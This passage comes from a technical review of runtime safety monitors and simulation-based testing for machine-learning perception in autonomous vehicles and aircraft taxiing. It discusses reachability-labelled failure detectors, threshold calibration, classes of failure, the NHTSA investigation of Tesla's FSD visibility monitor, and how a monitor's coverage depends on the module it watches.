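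for every run τ that produces the observations σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, τ followed by τ′ meets φ.

This is strict, because many different situations can produce the same observations. If one continuation in a thousand ends in a crash, a perfect monitor must raise an alarm in all thousand cases. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a risk threshold instead. In simplified notation, the monitor raises an alarm when

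Σ over τ of P(τ) · P(σ | τ) · r(τ) > c.

Here P(τ) is the probability of the run τ, and P(σ | τ) is the probability that the sensors report σ during that run, which allows for sensor errors. The risk of the run is r(τ), and c is the threshold. Torfah's example is an aircraft on its landing approach, whose monitor must estimate the risk of hitting a vehicle on the ground from the uncertain reports of a perception module.

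This sum also depends on how common the observation is. Suppose one observation occurs in 1% of cases and is followed by a crash half the time, while another occurs in 60% of cases and is followed by a crash 1% of the time. With a risk of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the sums are 0.005 and 0.006, so a threshold of 0.0055 triggers an alarm only for the much less dangerous observation. Dividing each sum by the probability of its observation corrects this, giving 50% and 1%. Both calculations require someone to supply the probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a way to learn them as a Markov model, which describes a system as states with probabilities of moving from one to the next.

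### Fifty rounds of refinement

Torfah and Seshia evaluated their method on a driving case study. Cluitmans, in a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, applied a variant of the method to three simple scenarios in which a car had to avoid a parked car, and recorded how the monitor changed from round to round. The moving car had idealised distance sensors and no perception network, so the experiment tests the learning loop but not the monitoring of perception.

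The monitor read five signals: the distance to the parked car from the front left and front right corners, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It used the last five time steps, or half a second, to predict whether the cars would be in collision one second later. An alarm made the car brake. Each round added 2,000 simulated runs, and Cluitmans ran 50 rounds per scenario.

| Scenario | Runs with an alarm | Runs with a collision |
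|---|---|---|
| Parked car ahead; the monitor knows whether both cars are in the same lane | stable | none |
| Both cars in random lanes; the monitor has no lane signal | stable | almost none after about 20 rounds |
| The car pulls out from behind the parked car | almost 100% in some late rounds | few |

The first scenario only checks that the loop works, because its rules make the cars collide exactly when they share a lane. In the second, the decision tree grew by about 70 nodes in round 19, around the time the collisions nearly stopped. Every collision followed a late alarm, meaning the monitor had given no warning a full second earlier, so braking worked whenever the alarm came in time.

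In the third scenario, which involves more steering, refinement eventually made the monitor worse. By the end it raised an alarm in nearly every run, which prevents collisions only by keeping the car from driving. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting to the violations in the training data and considers the early monitors better overall. Engineers who use such a loop therefore need to keep the earlier versions and compare them on scenarios that none of the versions were trained on.

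Labeling the tests is also difficult once the monitor can apply the brakes, because nobody knows whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Cluitmans could not count false alarms for this reason. The simulated driver makes random choices, so repeating a test without the monitor does not show what would have happened in the original run. Letting the monitor record its alarms without braking in some of the tests would give clean labels for those.

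The simulator can also produce wrong labels. In the one Cluitmans used, colliding cars pass through each other, so a moment when they overlapped could be labelled safe because they had separated a second later. Cluitmans solved this by making the car stop on contact.

### Working backwards from a failure

Random runs rarely reach the conditions in which a good system fails. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore start from the failure and calculate which earlier states lead to it. Their test system is a small Cessna. A neural network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate its distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft at a constant 5 m/s. All the images come from the flight simulator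 X-Plane.

The aircraft fails if it leaves the runway, which at one airport means being 10 metres or more from the centreline. Let l(x) be the remaining distance to failure in state x, here 10 minus the distance from the centreline. The value of a state is the smallest remaining distance at any time during the next T seconds:

V(x) = min over t from 0 to T of l(state at time t).

This has the same form as the near-miss score that VerifAI computes for a drive, and a value of zero or less means failure. The difference is that reachability analysis computes it for all starting states together. In discrete steps, the rule is

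V(x) = min( l(x), V(next state) ),

where the value of the next state covers one step less.

Suppose the aircraft drifts from 7 metres to 8.5 and then to 10.2. The remaining distances are 3, 1.5 and −0.2, so all three states have the value −0.2. The image taken at 7 metres therefore counts as a failure image, even though the aircraft is still well inside the runway. If the controller had steered back after 8.5 metres, the first two states would have had the value 1.5 and their images would have counted as safe.

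The calculation saves time because the simulator renders each state once, and every path through that state can reuse the result. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating complete runs from a million states would take about 70 days. Their calculation took about 15 hours, mostly spent rendering images and running TaxiNet on them. They train a second neural network to approximate V for every position, heading, time of day and type of cloud.

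From some positions, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night, a failure that is hard to predict. In daylight, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dark to detect. From other positions, the aircraft failed only at night, because TaxiNet could no longer detect the centreline.

The calculation is harder for cars. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), the earlier version of this work, used a table with 101 values for each of three variables, or about a million entries. Two more variables at the same resolution would bring the total to about ten billion. The neural approximation avoids the table but introduces its own errors, which carry over into the failure labels.

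Streets also contain people who make their own choices. Reachability analysis can treat a pedestrian's choices as a disturbance and assume the worst, but many ordinary scenes would then count as failures. Chakraborty and colleagues leave self-driving cars to future work.

### From failure states to a failure detector

The calculation is far too slow to run in a moving vehicle, and it needs the true state, so Chakraborty and colleagues use it only to label images. They render images from random states and conditions, and automatically label each one as a failure if its state has a value of zero or less. They then train a standard image classifier on 240,000 images to estimate the probability that the current image is a failure. The training images show three runways in the morning and at night, while the test images show those three and two others in the evening.

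The detector learned some distinctions that the researchers had worked out by hand. It flags images with misleading runway markings. It also flags certain daytime images but not their night-time counterparts, in which centreline lights help TaxiNet find its position.

Three other detectors served as comparisons:

- Labels based on TaxiNet's error mark an image as a failure if the estimate is too far from the truth. These labels flagged states from which the aircraft recovered and overlooked states in which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway.
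- An ensemble of five TaxiNet versions raises an alarm when their estimates differ too much. In some failure states all five agreed on a wrong answer, and in some safe states near the centreline they disagreed.
- SCOD, a method that looks for inputs unlike the training data in their effect on the network's weights, came closer but still missed many failures on one side of the runway.

Chakraborty and colleagues present this comparison as maps of the state space and give no recall or false-alarm rates for the alternatives, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The maps treat the calculated failure states as the truth, and the new detector was trained on labels from the same kind of calculation. This standard is reasonable because it measures whether the aircraft leaves the runway, which is what matters, but the alternatives were designed to find unreliable estimates, not to predict where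 the aircraft ends up.

The mismatch between estimation errors and failed runs is the more general result. It supports labelling by the outcome of the drive when the monitor is meant to prevent accidents. However, the resulting monitor is specific to one controller and one speed. A different controller could recover from states in which this one fails, so the labels near the boundary would have to change.

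### What the fallback prevented

When the detector flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s, and it keeps slowing until an image looks safe again or the aircraft stops. With this fallback, the share of the state space from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Gupta and colleagues had reached 18.24% with the same fallback and an earlier detector. The extra computation lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 images a second.

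More than half of the failure states remained, although the detector recognises nearly all failure images. One reason is that the fallback slows the aircraft very gently. At 25 images a second, the deceleration is 0.25 m/s², so the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. At the same deceleration, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need almost 400 metres. In some states, the aircraft is also so close to the runway edge, and pointing outwards, that hardly any response would help.

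The 42% may overstate the fallback's benefit. The original calculation covers the next ten seconds, and a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the edge. If the calculation with the fallback used the same period, some of the departures it counts as prevented could have happened later. The figure also weights every state equally, whereas a real aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline.

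Chakraborty and colleagues tried a second fallback, in which the controller takes the position from a simulated satellite receiver whenever the detector raises an alarm. This also removed many failure states. But if another sensor is good enough to take over after an alarm, a car should probably use it all the time. Such a fallback makes most sense when the other sensor takes a lot of resources to run or is usually less accurate than the camera.

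### Setting the threshold from tests

For a classifier, the usual alarm threshold is a probability of 0.5. Threshold calibration replaces this habit with test results. In the taxiing study it worked as follows:

1. Set aside failure images that the detector did not train on.
2. Let the detector assign each one a probability of failure.
3. Choose the threshold so that the desired share of them, here 99.5%, lies at or above it.

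The resulting threshold was 0.019, so the detector raises an alarm even when it assigns an image a 98% probability of being safe. This procedure is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that adds a small correction for the number of images.

The table gives the test results in percent, with clear weather before the slash and overcast after it. Recall is the share of failure images that raise an alarm, and accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly.

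| Airport | In training | Recall at 0.5 | Recall at 0.019 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 98.8 / 96.5 | 99.5 / 98.3 | 95.3 / 96.9 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.4 / 99.2 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 98.8 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
| Eielson | yes | 98.1 / 97.7 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 98.9 |
| Newark | no | 95.3 / 96.7 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
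| San Francisco | no | 99.4 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 84.8 / 82.1 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

Recall rose in all ten conditions but reached the 99.5% target in only five. The detector missed 1.9% of the failure images in clear weather at Newark, almost four times the permitted 0.5%. Three of the five conditions that fell short were at airports from the training set, so a new time of day was enough to cause a shortfall. The detector caught nearly every failure at San Francisco, but it raised false alarms on 27% to 30% of all images there.

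Chakraborty and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee and state that it requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Their evening tests deliberately violate this condition. Zheng and colleagues are stricter and classify calibrated thresholds as empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

As in a perception contract, engineers prove properties of the controller and use data to estimate the network's error. For example, they can prove that the rule "brake when the reported distance is less than the stopping distance plus a margin" works if the margin is large enough, but they need tests to choose the margin. If perception overestimates the distance by at most 1.8 metres in 99% of the simulated runs, they may choose 1.8 metres. That margin is based on a finite set of runs and is valid only as long as the network and the surroundings stay the same.

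When engineers calibrate a threshold on failures from a steered search, the detection rate also applies only to the mix of failures that the search produced, which can differ greatly from the mix on the road. In one of Bernhard's left-turn scenarios, for example, 80 of the 91 failures came from the unlit street at dusk. A threshold that flags 87 of the 91 meets a target of 95%, but it could flag all 80 of those and miss four of the other eleven. Engineers can reduce the problem by grouping failures by cause and calibrating on each group separately, though small groups give imprecise thresholds.

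### Failures the simulator cannot show

A detector trained on simulated failures may recognize only failures like those. In the taxiing study, one test runway had yellow lines, which caused errors in TaxiNet that led the aircraft off course. The detector predicted these failures poorly because none of the three training runways had yellow lines. The researchers found this gap because the simulator could draw yellow lines and they had kept some runways for testing. If no simulated runway had had yellow lines, the tests would not have revealed the problem.

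Similarly, an environment model without wheelchair users gives a monitor for the pedestrian detector no examples of them to learn from. The monitor might still raise an alarm if a wheelchair user appears in conditions it associates with failure, such as an unlit street.

Simulation can also produce failures that would not happen on real roads. A monitor trained on Bernhard's dusk failures could learn to raise an alarm at every sunset, even in a city where the street lamps come on earlier. Such false failures raise the monitor's false-alarm rate, and real failures missing from the simulation lower its detection coverage. Testing the monitor on more simulated images does not reveal either problem.

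Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding images from the new surroundings to the calibration set. When they did so, average recall over all ten conditions rose from 99.2% to 99.5%, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%, and recall at Newark was still below the target. This remedy needs labelled failures from the new surroundings. The researchers could calculate these labels because the new surroundings were simulated too. On a real road, collecting such failures means letting the vehicle come close to failure, which Chakraborty and colleagues note may not be practical with costly hardware in safety-critical situations.

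An easier way to check for false alarms is to install the monitor in cars with human drivers, let it record alarms without acting on them, and look for conditions in which it often raises an alarm while the object list is correct. This would expose the sunset problem within a few evenings. It is much less useful for finding missed failures, which are rare and leave no alarm in the record.

### From an alarm to a new scenario

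Engineers can also use alarms to decide what to test next. Automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space and parks with nobody inside, is a good example because the site is small and the speeds are low. The European research project FOCETA, on continuous engineering for trustworthy autonomous systems, chose it as a case study. The incident and figures below are invented.

A car drives through a garage at 10 km/h. Its lidar registers something solid 6 metres ahead, but the camera network reports a free lane. The monitor that compares the two sensors raises an alarm, and the car stops. Engineers then go through these steps:

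1. They retrieve the recording of the seconds around the alarm, including the raw sensor data, the object list, the car's position and the rule that triggered the alarm.
2. They find out what was there. The images show a chrome shopping trolley standing sideways, so the alarm was justified.
3. They write a scenario. It fixes what matters in the recording, the trolley in the lane, and leaves the rest variable: its distance, its angle, the lamps and the wetness of the floor.
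4. They search this scenario for failures. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 60 end with the car touching the trolley, nearly all of them under dim lamps with the trolley sideways.
5. They repair the component, for instance by retraining the network with images of trolleys, or they change the ODD so that the car parks only in areas without trolleys.
6. They repeat the old tests together with the new ones, and recalibrate the monitor.

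The search in the fourth step makes an alarm more valuable than a single bug report because it shows which conditions make the car miss the trolley, whereas the recording shows only one trolley at one angle. If the simulated car never misses the trolley, the simulator probably draws chrome too simply, and engineers have to replay the recorded images instead. A replay shows whether the repaired network detects this trolley, but the recorded images do not change when the car brakes or steers differently.

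Zheng and colleagues recommend storing each failure with the objects and conditions involved, the uncertainty at the time and the preceding events, and grouping similar failures. Without grouping, the workload would be unmanageable. Most alarms from the monitor in *TRIM* were false at its most sensitive setting. A team that wrote a scenario for every alarm from such a monitor would spend most of its time on scenes that the detector had handled correctly. False alarms show where to improve the monitor, so they belong in its training data rather than in the list of perception failures.

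Experiments support the repair step, though again with the simulated aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images from one runway to TaxiNet's original training data and retrained it. The set of failure states shrank by 20%, and TaxiNet's average error fell by 10% on a runway that had contributed no new images. However, the retrained version did worse than the original from some positions, and it still failed where another runway joined from the right, a situation missing from the added images. Testers therefore have to rerun old tests after every repair, including those that the previous version passed.

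### Keeping the safety case up to date

Before release, developers usually write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, with evidence for each claim. An alarm can show that one of those claims is wrong, and a repair can invalidate the evidence for others. Part of the safety case for the parking car might look like this after the incident:

| Claim | Evidence | After the trolley alarm and the retraining |
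|---|---|---|
| The car stops within 1 metre once it brakes | Proof about the controller, brake tests | Still valid |
| The network detects every obstacle over 40 cm tall within 8 metres | Simulated runs with the old network | Refuted for trolleys; engineers must repeat the runs |
| The monitor catches 95% of missed obstacles | Recordings of the old network's errors | Needs new recordings and a new threshold |
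| The environment model includes every common obstacle in the garage | Site inspection | Refuted until the model includes trolleys |

Zheng and colleagues propose continuous assurance cases, in which data from operation can strengthen, weaken or overturn existing claims. Each claim would list its evidence and the assumptions that evidence depends on. If a retrained network still meets its contract with the planner, engineers would need to renew only the evidence about the network. If the format or meaning of its output changes, claims about the planner and the controller could also become invalid. A change in the surroundings may invalidate a threshold's calibration even if the car remains safe.

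They also warn against merging proofs, simulation results and road data into a single confidence score, because the score would hide which assumptions have failed. For the example in the table above, the score might drop from 97% to 93% after the alarm, but an engineer could not tell from this that the problem is in the environment model and not the brakes.

This part of the loop is a research agenda. Zheng and colleagues say that the field still needs principled rules for how evidence should change over time, and they report no vehicle whose safety case updates itself. The record-keeping looks feasible with existing tools, because it mostly requires a version number for each network, test set and threshold. Judging whether an old result still applies to a new network is harder. A contract with an error limit of 2 metres helps only if further tests show that the new network meets it.

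### Errors that leave no alarm

When alarms determine which tests are written, the system improves where the monitor already works. Suppose a fleet's pedestrian detector makes 100 hazardous errors in a year. In 80 of them it misses someone in dark clothes, and the monitor catches 90% of these. In the other 20 it misses a wheelchair user, and the monitor catches 5%. The log contains 72 justified alarms for people in dark clothes and one for a wheelchair user. Missed wheelchair users make up a fifth of the errors but just over 1% of the logged alarms, so a team that starts with the largest group of alarms may never reach them.

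A developer who judges a repair by the fall in the alarm rate can also overestimate the improvement. If retraining removes nine tenths of the errors with dark clothes, 28 hazardous errors remain and about 8 of them raise an alarm. Justified alarms have then fallen by 89% but hazardous errors by only 72%, because the monitor misses most of the errors that remain.

Inspecting random recordings in which no alarm sounded avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. If one short recording in 10,000 contains an unnoticed error, engineers have to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can do much of this work after the drive, because it can use images that the car recorded later. If the detector missed a pedestrian at 40 metres but found them at 15, the software can trace the pedestrian back through the recording and label the earlier images as failures. This doesn't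 work for someone the detector misses at every distance. Other sensors may detect that person, or a safety driver may brake for them, so developers should turn those events into test scenarios even when no alarm sounded.

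## Which failures each measure catches and which it misses

An error is found before an accident only if a test reproduces it or a monitor responds to it, and both depend largely on the kind of failure. The entries in this table are judgements based on studies of different systems, not measured rates.

| Failure class | Model-based testing | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic weakness inside the modelled conditions | Usually finds it if earlier results steer the search | Catches it if the conditions look unusual or resemble failures in its training data |
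| Confident error on ordinary-looking input | Recognises it, but only if a test contains it | Misses many; does better with a second sensor or training on known errors |
| Object or condition absent from the environment model | Misses it | Can catch it if it changes much of the image or another sensor registers it |
| Sensor degradation such as glare, fog or dirt | Finds the effects that the simulator can render | Catches many severe cases, often misses mild or local ones |
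| Failure that appears only in simulation | Reports it as real | Has nothing to catch, but can learn false alarms from it |
| Alarm that comes too late to act on | Reveals it if the tests include the monitor and the fallback | Fails by definition |
| Drift after release | Misses it until engineers update the model and repeat the tests | Notices large changes, but its own reference data also go out of date |
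| Condition missing from both the environment model and the monitor's data | Misses it | Misses it, unless a check works without such data |

### Weaknesses inside the modelled conditions

Tests work best when the environment model includes the conditions in which the detector fails and when the search uses the results of earlier runs. In Bernhard's left-turn scenario, for example, evolutionary testing found dozens of failures that random testing missed.

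A component much like a runtime monitor can also guide the search. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, which calculates the states a simulated car could reach next and marks the moments when it nearly failed. It then makes small random changes to the scenario around each near miss. In CARLA, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor, and it was faster than both. Combining it with DriveFuzz, another test generator, improved failure detection by up to 94%. However, finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more weaknesses, since most of the failures in Bernhard's left-turn scenario had the same cause.

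A monitor is more likely to catch a systematic weakness if the conditions that trigger it differ noticeably from the training data. An unlit street at dusk is darker than most training images, so a brightness check might raise an alarm. But if a detector misses people who limp, nothing about the image as a whole is unusual.

### Confident errors on ordinary images

A detector can also be confidently wrong about an image that looks normal. Tests in simulation expose such an error if they include a scene that triggers it, because the simulator's object list doesn't depend on the network's confidence. A monitor in the car has much less information than the simulator for detecting the error.

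Researchers measure what monitors can still detect by making simulated cars fail in two ways. They change the input, for instance by adding snow or darkness, or they put faults into the driving network, such as those caused by inadequate training. A badly trained network can fail on ordinary images, which is the kind of failure this row of the table covers.

This line of work began with SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested it on 765 labelled collisions and departures from the road, collected in a driving simulator with injected rain, snow and changes between day and night. SelfOracle had a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. It scored twice as high as DeepRoad, an earlier method of checking input images, on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms.

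In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used more than 250 failures of both kinds from over 70 simulations. They explain that an autoencoder is poorly suited to detecting a faulty network because its only connection to that network is their shared training set. The autoencoder reconstructs a familiar image well even when the network steers badly.

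Their monitors measure the driving network's uncertainty. The more successful one, a deep ensemble, consists of several copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and it raises an alarm when the spread of their outputs exceeds a threshold set in normal driving. For example, if five copies steer by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, compared with 4.4 degrees if they steer by 2, 9, −4, 6 and 1 degrees.

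The ensembles predicted most failures without any false alarms, and both of the uncertainty methods gave warnings several seconds ahead. Compared with SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that analyses which parts of the image the network attends to, the uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures. The best configuration reached an F₃ score of 94%, where

F₃ = 10·P·R / (9·P + R).

P (precision) is the share of alarms that are justified, and R (recall) is the share of failures predicted. A monitor with no false alarms scores 94% on F₃ if it predicts about 93% of the failures. But a monitor that predicts every failure gets the same score even if 39% of its alarms are false, because F₃ gives much more weight to recall than to precision.

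Ayerdi and colleagues separated the two causes and got much worse results for ensembles. They also used simulated data from the ThirdEye work, but their ensemble warned of only about a quarter of the departures, whatever the cause. A likely reason is that their threshold lies above every value from normal laps, so it suppresses many justified alarms along with most of the false ones.

In the same simulator data, the autoencoder predicted most of the failures of faulty networks, which is surprising because it examines only images. One possible explanation is that a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera records views that were rare in training. The autoencoder would then be detecting the drift rather than the steering error that caused it, which would leave less time to respond.

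These studies are limited as evidence about perception because their networks steer the car directly and produce no object list, so none of the failures is a missed pedestrian. The failures also come from injected weather and faulty networks rather than from a guided search, so the monitors may do worse on the rare failures that such a search finds.

### False alarms per minute

A false-alarm rate per image is hard to relate to driving, because one unusual situation can trigger alarms on several consecutive images. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore groups consecutive alarms into events. Its monitors predict whether a neural network's planned path will lead to a collision within three seconds. The researchers tested them with four planners on 50 minutes of recorded driving from nuScenes.

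A monitor called RiskMonitor-G detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of collision episodes when its threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and between 70.9% and 83.9% when it allowed one every 30 seconds. The recorded car did not follow the planned paths, which would have led to a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. A real car gets into danger much less often. If it met one genuine hazard in 100 hours of driving, the stricter threshold would produce 3,000 false alarms per hazard and still miss about half of them.

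The paper notes that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure a false-alarm rate suitable for a product, such as one an hour. Its results therefore do not show that such a monitor is ready for use.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng and colleagues try to improve the monitor by generating tests based on its mistakes. They train a first monitor and compare its risk scores with the collisions that follow. They then search for scenarios similar to those it judged wrongly, avoiding areas with many earlier tests, and train the next version on the new drives.

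On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this search gave an F1 score up to 13.2 points higher than uniform sampling and a search for crashes did with the same simulation budget. Unlike F₃, F1 weights false alarms and missed failures equally. A search for crashes wastes runs on crashes that the monitor already predicts.

### Unmodelled objects and simulated artefacts

Model-based tests cannot reveal a failure that involves something the environment model leaves out. A monitor can, because it processes real images, but it is more likely to detect something unfamiliar that fills more of the image. Snow changes nearly every pixel, whereas a wheelchair user 30 metres away might cover only 43 by 23 pixels in an image of 1,280 by 720, or about 0.1%. Even if an autoencoder reconstructed that patch ten times worse than the rest, the average error for the image would rise by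 only about 1%.

The good results with snow and darkness are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will notice an unfamiliar object. Comparing camera and lidar is more promising.

A failure that exists only in simulation causes the opposite problem, false alarms on real roads, as in the example of Bernhard's dusk failures. Simulation can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the experiments by Ayerdi and colleagues, the autoencoder did far worse on the rover than in the simulator. The two tests also used different disturbances, so the change of vehicle may not explain the whole gap, but a high detection rate in a simulator still needs to be confirmed on a real vehicle.

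### Alarms that come too late

An alarm prevents an accident only if the fallback has enough time to work. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The delay between the alarm and the start of braking is r, and the car then brakes with deceleration a. It covers v·r + v²/(2a) before it stops. Dividing this distance by the speed gives the shortest useful warning time before the collision:

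T = r + v / (2a).

The following figures assume full braking at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds for automatic braking or 2.5 seconds for a driver who was not expecting to act.

| Speed | Automatic braking | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.1 s (15 m) | 3.4 s (47 m) |
| 110 km/h | 2.1 s (64 m) | 4.4 s (135 m) |

An alarm two seconds before a collision at 50 km/h is therefore early enough for automatic braking but much too late for the driver. *EvoEye*'s median warning time was 4.2 seconds on motorways and 2.8 seconds in cities. At the speeds in the table, these times would be long enough for automatic braking but slightly too short for the driver, and half of the warnings were even shorter.

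The usual way of scoring monitors hides this difference. Cheng and colleagues label a moment t as dangerous if a collision follows within H seconds:

y_t = 1 if 0 < t_collision − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

If a measure accepts any alarm before an accident as a correct prediction, it also accepts one raised half a second before impact, so the warning time has to be reported separately. To measure detection coverage, engineers should count an accident as detected only if the first alarm came at least T seconds before it.

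Tests can expose late alarms, as Cluitmans's tests did, if the monitor and the fallback both run in the simulated car. When the fallback is a human, the tests also need a realistic reaction time, which a simulator cannot supply by itself.

### Glare, dust and Tesla's cameras

Monitors should perform well on sensor degradation, since fog or dirt can change large parts of the image. In the landing study, however, the out-of-distribution monitor performed far better on heavy noise than on blur. Glare can also affect only part of the image, so a low sun may hide the car ahead while average brightness stays within the normal range.

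The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a case of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. When Tesla began to remove radar from the system in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

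NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. It covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the time NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the problem to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

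The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

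The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla did not say the update would have prevented them.

The nine crashes, and the figure of three out of nine, do not show the monitor's detection coverage, because the file excludes drives in which a timely warning led the driver to brake and avoid a crash. It contains only cases in which the original system, the driver or both failed. The update was also a response to known problems, so its effect on these crashes is weak evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

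NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The agency has concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An engineering analysis is an open investigation, not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

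On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) breaks the warning time into steps, several of which would lengthen the delay r in the calculation above. Tesla has to state the time between:

- the first appearance of an obscuring condition and its detection
- detection and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- detection and the alert to the driver
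- the alert and disengagement.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, what its thresholds are, how many correct and false detections it makes, and how many training examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. The agency asks about software changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections.

A timely alarm can also fail because the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

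Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those on crash data, test records, software changes and driver alerts, to 23 September. In October, a timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation.

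The case illustrates the table's rows on sensor degradation and late alarms. It does not show how well model-based testing works, because in its published documents the regulator asks for Tesla's test records but does not describe what testing the company had done. The crashes could have happened after a thorough test programme whose results Tesla misjudged, or after one that included no glare.

### Drift after release

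Roads, cameras and software change once a car is on sale, for example when a new type of delivery vehicle appears, a lens gets scratched, or an update replaces the perception network. Earlier test results still describe the old network in the old environment model, but they become less relevant to the car on the road. The monitor's reference data become outdated too. Cheng and colleagues note that developers typically build a monitor once, from a fixed data set, so it remains limited to the behaviour in those data.

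A sudden change may trigger many alarms, but a slow one can stay below the alarm threshold in every image. For example, if a city replaces its street lamps and the average brightness at night rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, no individual image looks unusual. But over 10,000 independent images, the standard error of the average is a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the shift is ten times the standard error and easy to detect. Developers can therefore find gradual drift by comparing data across a fleet, even when the monitor in each car raises no alarm, but they still have to test whether the change affects the detector.

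Software updates need to be compared with earlier versions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for such comparisons and for its definition of "regressions", a term that Tesla often uses in internal documents as a metric of system performance. An average over all drives would not be enough, because an update can improve detection in clear weather and make it worse in glare. Repeating the old failure scenarios after each update would show whether a known problem has returned, but not whether the update has created a new one.

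### Conditions missing from both measures

If neither the environment model nor the monitor's data include wheelchair users, a detector that misses them passes its tests and triggers few alarms, just as a detector without this weakness would. The yellow runway lines in the taxiing study could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

The environment model and the monitor are likely to miss the same conditions when engineers build both from the same recordings. Drawing more samples from the model or training more on the recordings doesn't help, because neither contains the missing condition. Of the monitors described so far, the lidar check for any solid object is the best candidate for catching these failures, but camera-only systems lack it.

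Otherwise the first evidence of a failure may be a driver intervention or an accident, and developers can overlook even an accident. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period under investigation.

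## How the monitor's coverage depends on the system it watches

There is a tempting shortcut for estimating how often a dangerous perception error will get past the monitor. Engineers first test the perception module alone and estimate its rate of hazardous errors, λ. They then measure the monitor's detection coverage c separately, for instance in simulation, and multiply:

uncaught errors = λ × (1 − c).

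With 100 hazardous errors per million kilometres and a coverage of 91%, the monitor would miss 9 errors per million kilometres. This calculation saves a lot of testing, because engineers no longer have to wait for the rare errors that the monitor misses. After retraining the network, they would only need to measure the error rate λ again and could keep the old coverage c.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe this solution and call it illusory. The formula is correct for a single version of the module if both measurements come from the same kind of driving. It fails when engineers treat c as a fixed property of the monitor and reuse its value for another version of the module.

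### Coverage as an average over kinds of error

Suppose the monitor catches a share c_k of the hazardous errors of kind k, and that kind makes up a share w_k of all hazardous errors. Then

c = Σ over k of w_k · c_k.

The shares w_k depend on the perception module, so retraining the module changes them. In an invented example, the monitor catches 99% of kind A errors and 20% of kind B errors. The figures are per million kilometres.

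| | Kind A | Kind B | All hazardous errors | Uncaught | Coverage |
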